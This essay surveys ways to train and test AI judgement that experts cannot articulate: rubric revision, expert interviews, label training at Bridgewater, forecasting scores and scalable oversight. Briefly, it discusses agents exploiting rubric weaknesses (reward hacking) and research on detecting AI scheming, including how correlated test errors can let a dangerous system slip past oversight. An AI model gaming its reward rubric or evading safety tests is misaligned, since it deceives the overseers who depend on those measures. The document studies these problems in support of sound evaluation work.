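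On pairs of answers for which existing benchmarks already identify the better one, rubrics from RubricArmor picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the agent wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and to 71.7% when it looked for weaknesses without writing answers. Models trained on the improved rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

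Adding criteria about what to avoid may not fix a rubric that mostly rewards what a response includes, if the added criteria are poor. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that such criteria are hard to write because doing so requires predicting the model's most common or most serious mistakes.

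Developers can rely less on prediction if they revise the rubric during training, once they see what the model has started to do. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical model, the designer similarly does better if she can update the objective as the system acts on it. Motwani and colleagues use a curriculum that also changes the reward during training, but it draws on criteria written in advance, so it can't respond to a problem that nobody anticipated.

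RubricArmor can't repair a defect that its agents don't detect. In its main experiments, the same language model writes the flawed answers, confirms the defects and revises the rubric. The model can correct a false statement about Paris because it has learned where Paris is. But it may never write a contract summary that gives a risk too little weight in a way only an experienced lawyer would notice, or may not detect the flaw if it does.

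## How can judgement that experts cannot state be trained and tested?

A senior lawyer may see at once that a contract summary gives a risk too little weight, but be unable to say how she knows. A developer who wants a model to judge summaries as she does can question her about particular examples to help her state more of her reasoning, or can train the model on her verdicts without an explanation. Later events sometimes show which summaries served clients well, so the developer can check her verdicts instead of assuming they were right. If nobody can judge the work reliably, the developer has to train the model on easier tasks or split the work into parts that people can judge.

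### Questions about particular cases

Experts asked for their rules tend to give the textbook ones, so the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked about incidents instead. Their critical decision method, published in 1989, grew out of studies of fire commanders. The interviewer asks the expert for one difficult case she handled herself and goes through it with her several times. First she tells the story. Then they build a timeline and mark where she made a decision or changed her mind about what was happening. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected and what else she considered. Finally, he asks what a novice might have missed, or what she would have done if one fact had been different.

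One lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement beneath them. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense. When Klein questioned him, he recalled that the fire hadn't reacted to water as a small kitchen fire should, and that the room was too hot and too quiet. Each of these cues could go on a checklist.

An interviewer might pick a draft of the contract summary that the lawyer sent back and ask which sentence first bothered her. She may recall that the draft put two paragraphs about notices before the suspension clause, and that this client often pays late. The interviewer could then ask whether she would have sent it back for a client that always pays on time. If not, the criterion is that the summary should start with the clauses the client is likely to trigger.

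People can also invent sensible reasons for a judgement they made on other grounds. A developer can test for this by applying the new criteria to summaries that the lawyer hasn't discussed and comparing the results with her verdicts.

Zou and Xu use a two-person interview to record how experts judge fiction. They think experts writing alone skip steps that seem obvious to them, so an interviewer questions each judgement. An hour of conversation yields about 10 to 20 written chains of reasoning, so their set of about 100 would take 5 to 10 hours. The interviewer stops when more questions would only make the expert invent reasons, but knowing when to stop also takes judgement that nobody has written down.

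Labelled examples can partly replace the interviewer. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a language model drafted checks for reports on the weaknesses in a set of test environments, then revised them once using 36 labelled reports and an LLM judge's verdicts on those reports. It learned that advice on fixing a weakness was optional, and it added a check that the report mentioned all the other real weaknesses. The share of the 24 correct reports that passed ranged from about 4% to 96% depending on the rubric's content, while changing how the rubric was presented or which model judged usually moved that share by only a few points.

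### Comparing experts' work with a model's

Published work is another source of criteria, because it shows what experts do without their having to explain it. Researchers at Meta tried this in September 2026, hoping to reduce "AI slop", the fluent but empty AI writing that people complain about. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. LLM judges then compared the two versions in both orders.

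The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task in the usual way, the AI-written section scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to reward breadth and smooth prose, and to penalise authors for deliberate omissions. A model trained on such scores would learn to write broader, smoother prose and to leave less out.

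In Meta's remedy, called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, researchers first revise the instructions that a model follows to write rubrics, repeating this until the experts' sections outscore the model's. They then train a writing model on the resulting rubrics, look for weaknesses in its new output, and revise the instructions again. In an early check on 52 sections, the experts' average score on held-out papers started 4.2 points below the model's and finished 2.76 points above it after seven rounds. Because the revision changes the instructions rather than an individual rubric, it also applies to papers the researchers haven't seen.

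The method assumes that an expert's section is better than a model's, though nobody has to say why. Some published introductions are poor, and a model may sometimes write a better one. The revised rubrics could also reward signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality, much as a model predicting popular stories can rely on false clues. To test how often the assumption holds, other experts could choose the better section without knowing who wrote each one.

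Meta trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. On a scale that puts human writing at 10, the best trained version scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. Readers preferred the trained model's stories by 19 to 1.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, posted that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The 38 human votes can't support that claim, because they all compare the trained model with its untrained version. They are good evidence that training helped, but they don't show whether readers would choose the trained model's work over an expert's. For Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes this partly to the weaker model that judged the writing during training,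 and acknowledges that the learned rubrics may favour its own model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, also uses expert-aligned rubrics to improve how research agents communicate.

### Learning from experts' labels

The investment firm Bridgewater trained a model more directly, on its investors' verdicts. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes six tasks that the firm's analysts do every day. In three, the model decides whether a document is relevant, for example to a senior investor or to the direction of interest rates. In the other three, it separates original analysis from boilerplate, the standard text that recurs in every issue.

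Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. They would skip an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about his threat of new tariffs on China, although both combine geopolitics and finance. The researchers first gave leading models a plain statement of each task and then instructions written by the firm's experts. The table shows the share of documents that each model labelled as the investors did, averaged over the six tasks.

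| Model | Plain prompt | Expert-written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

No model reached the 80% that investors said they would need to trust a system in their daily work. The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open model, on labelled examples. Bridgewater reports that it reached 84.7%, at less than a thirteenth of the cost per task.

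The table suggests that the experts could put most of their judgement into words once someone asked, although the researchers present the result as a success for judgement that experts can't state. Better instructions raised GPT 5.5's score by 29.7 percentage points, and the trained model scored another 6.5 points higher. One useful change replaced the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's share offering, for example, is relevant to finance but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. The plain prompt didn't include this distinction, though it can be stated in one sentence.

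Even the last 6.5 points may not measure tacit knowledge. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT*, the other models failed because the right answers depended on Bridgewater's private workflows. Some of those workflows may be easy to describe to an outsider, which would make the knowledge relational in Collins's sense. The comparison also changes both the model and the method. Testing Qwen3-235B with the expert-written prompt, before and after training, would separate their effects.

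Bridgewater began with labels from outside workers who weren't experts, and many were wrong. Sending every document to an investor would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on these labels and used it to relabel the same documents. Where the new label differed from the original, either the document was difficult or the original label was wrong, and an expert decided the label. This method finds isolated mistakes well. But if the outside workers all made the same mistake, the model would learn to repeat it, and no expert would see the document.

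The first attempt at training still fell short of 80%, and the researchers had to change the training procedure as well as the labels. Training on one batch from each task in turn, for example, worked much better than mixing the tasks within a batch. A failed attempt to learn from labels is therefore weak evidence that they contain nothing more to learn.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an evaluation by Bridgewater and its partner, Thinking Machines Lab. Both have a commercial interest in the result, since Bridgewater is promoting its AI work and Thinking Machines Lab supplied the training service. The researchers tested the model on documents they had kept out of training, but they don't report how often two investors agree. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the model is about as consistent with investors as they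 are with one another, which would be true if they agree on 85% of documents, or still misses a good deal of their standard, as it would if they agree on 98%.

### Training on experts' reasoning

A label records what an expert decided, while a written chain of reasoning also records some of what led to the decision. Zou and Xu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small model, on their roughly 100 interview records, hoping it would learn more per example from reasoning than from verdicts. They had earlier tried to break judgements of fiction into a multi-level tree of separate qualities, but gave up.

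They measure success by how strongly the model's expectations respond to the demands on a passage, which come from the author's intention, the audience and the way the real world works. The measure is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is a creative choice, Y is the set of demands, H(X) is the model's uncertainty about the choice, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains given the demands. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight endings to a scene, an uncertainty of 3 bits. If the demands rule out all but two, 1 bit remains, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the demands had no effect on the model's probabilities, all eight endings would remain equally likely, and the mutual information would be 0.

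After training, this sensitivity rose on 20 literary items (p = 0.041) and didn't change significantly on factual ones. The evidence is weak. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. No person judged the model's writing, and a model can respond more strongly to what a scene requires and still choose a worse ending.

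Zou and Xu also give a theoretical reason why so few examples should be enough. Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so they argue that each informative example must help or at least do no harm. That theorem applies to a reasoner who updates correctly, but a small model trained repeatedly on 100 examples can memorise their quirks and become worse at judging new work. A more convincing test would train one model on the experts' reasoning and another on their verdicts alone, and ask other experts to compare what the two models write.

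Their criticism of existing data is useful even if the experiment does not hold up. In the public datasets they examined, comments on writing mostly concern craft, such as fluency and consistency. Few explain how a reader's expectations change during a scene, and even fewer explain how a person would really behave in the situation described. Training on more data of the same kind would not supply these missing explanations.

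### Letting events decide

Labels and interviews pass on the expert's mistakes along with her knowledge. Where events later show which answers were right, a developer can score the model's answers directly, without knowing how the model reached them. Forecasting is the clearest example. A forecaster gives the probability of an event, and a common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

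Under this rule, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, reporting 80% gives an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting either 100% or 60% would raise it to 0.20. The rule applies equally whether the forecaster uses a formula or relies on a feeling.

In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people also enter. The tournament ranked contestants by comparing their forecasts with what happened, so the system's developers didn't need the other contestants to agree on what good forecasting looks like. One win can still be partly luck. Suppose one model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 60%. If each answers its own set of independent questions, each needs about 180 before the expected difference in accuracy is twice its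 standard error.

Collecting that many results takes time. If every question takes six months to resolve, a developer who waits for each set of results before changing the model can change it only twice a year, while a developer working on mathematics can run thousands of checks in an afternoon. Asking all 180 questions at once doesn't shorten the wait, and it makes the results less independent because one surprise, such as a war, can decide many of them.

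Late scores also provide little information relative to the work needed to get them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks on which a model writes over a million tokens, or pieces of words, before it learns whether it succeeded. The result provides at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, the average falls to about 0.47 bits. The essay estimates that this kind of training provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But a bit that shows whether a whole project worked may be more useful than many bits that help the model predict the next word.

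Using past events avoids the wait for outcomes. Li and colleagues describe Graveyard Bench, in which an AI agent proposes research ideas and loses marks for any that past research has shown to be dead ends. These dead ends are drawn from medical practices that later trials overturned, clinical trials that didn't support their hypothesis, and psychological findings that failed to replicate. Researchers often judge by feel which ideas will fail, and the known outcomes make it possible to test that judgement.

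However, a model may remember the failures from its training. Using only results from after the training avoids this but leaves fewer cases. A benchmark of recorded failures also cannot test whether a model recognises a good idea that nobody has tried.

### When nobody can judge the work reliably

For some work, expert judgements are systematically wrong and the outcome comes too late to use. Bowkis and colleagues focus on one such case, research into whether the next AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). They discuss two remedies and think both have unsolved problems.

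The first approach is to train on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over, for example from predicting the results of honesty tests to designing better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns to predict flawed measurements. The easier task must also stay closely linked to the real one after training, when the model is used in situations it wasn't trained on. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about these new situations, because a developer can keep training the model on them as they arise.

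To choose an easier task, a developer needs either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or some way to score the real task. No adequate theory exists yet. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying several easier tasks on older models and testing each model on research completed after its training data ends, since older models have more such research to test on. The experiment can show which easier tasks worked for weaker systems, but not whether they will work for much stronger ones.

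The other remedy, called scalable oversight, is to split the work into parts that people can judge. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue about whether a piece of work is sound. They narrow their disagreement until it depends on a single step, and a person judges only that step. If the work is a contract summary, one system might claim that the contract gives no right to cancel, and the other would have to point to the clause that grants it. A client who is unable to review the whole contract could then check that clause.

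Bowkis and colleagues object that when a judgement is split into parts, some parts will be as fuzzy as the whole. A safety assessment might depend on how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large one, and experts disagree about such questions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

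Combining the parts of a judgement is also difficult, because errors in different parts can share a cause. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and would all miss the danger if it were false. If there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, the chance that all ten miss the danger is also about 5%, which is thousands of times higher. A reviewer who checked each test separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. Debate works best for a series of deductions, where one faulty step settles the matter, but a safety assessment has to weigh uncertain and overlapping evidence.

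A shorter body of evidence would have fewer hidden connections. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI system carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole body of research, because if it only selected the most important existing studies, people would have to trust its selection. A second system would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the existing ones, and its accuracy would be the new studies' score. This turns part of a fuzzy task into one that a program can check, though new studies that accurately captured mistaken research would also score well.

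Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, is more hopeful. He accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, because people can do little to check it except think about it. But he argues that much alignment research is experimental, and that AI systems that do it well could run a huge number of tests on oversight methods. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that interpreting those experiments requires fuzzy judgements.

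A reader on the forum LessWrong made a different criticism of Bowkis and colleagues, suggesting that they may have reduced science to an engineering problem for a single agent. Real research communities include people with different assumptions, who notice what others overlook. Using several AI systems might reproduce some of that variety, but systems trained with similar data and methods may share the assumption that causes all ten tests to fail.

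Optimists also point out that engineers usually learn from failures, and expect developers to correct misaligned systems as they find them. This is a good argument about systems whose failures are visible and limited, but not about the superhuman systems that worry Griffin and Bowkis and colleagues.

### What to leave to people

Training a model to imitate a judgement is worthwhile when people make that judgement often and mistakes do little harm. Bridgewater's model still mislabels about 15 in every 100 documents, which investors accept when choosing what to read. The same error rate would be unacceptable when deciding whether to sign a contract, and a firm that makes such a decision twice a year wouldn't have enough examples to train a model.

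Someone also has to decide what is worth doing. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to create benchmarks for other AI research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. When the agent worked alone, its benchmark was too easy to show much about what the best models can't do: Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100. The score was 83.1 when a person gave the goal in one sentence, asking for a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. It fell to 65.9 when a person also wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material.

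The comparison includes only one run without direction, in which the agent chose a different subject. Much of what the people contributed was also explicit, in the form of a written specification and a list of sources. The experiment therefore shows less about tacit knowledge than about the value of someone who knows what to ask for. Li and colleagues expect the advantage to change as models improve.

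Academic publishing may soon face the same question. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, a former associate editor of *Security Studies* recalls that submissions doubled or tripled and the journal came to reject 75% of them without review. Most of the bad AI-written papers were easy to spot. The editor worries more about competent ones, which would meet every usual standard of method but address questions of little interest. Choosing between them would depend on a sense of which questions matter, and reviewers often disagree about that.

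Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, proposes that AI systems record the faint signs experts respond to, such as growing tension in a project, and that experts over time confirm or reject the system's interpretations. The aim is to make expert judgement easier to review without fully automating it. Yuan reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether experts would keep up the work. For the contract summary, a modest version would flag clauses like those the lawyer has worried about before and leave her to decide which ones this client needs to hear about first.
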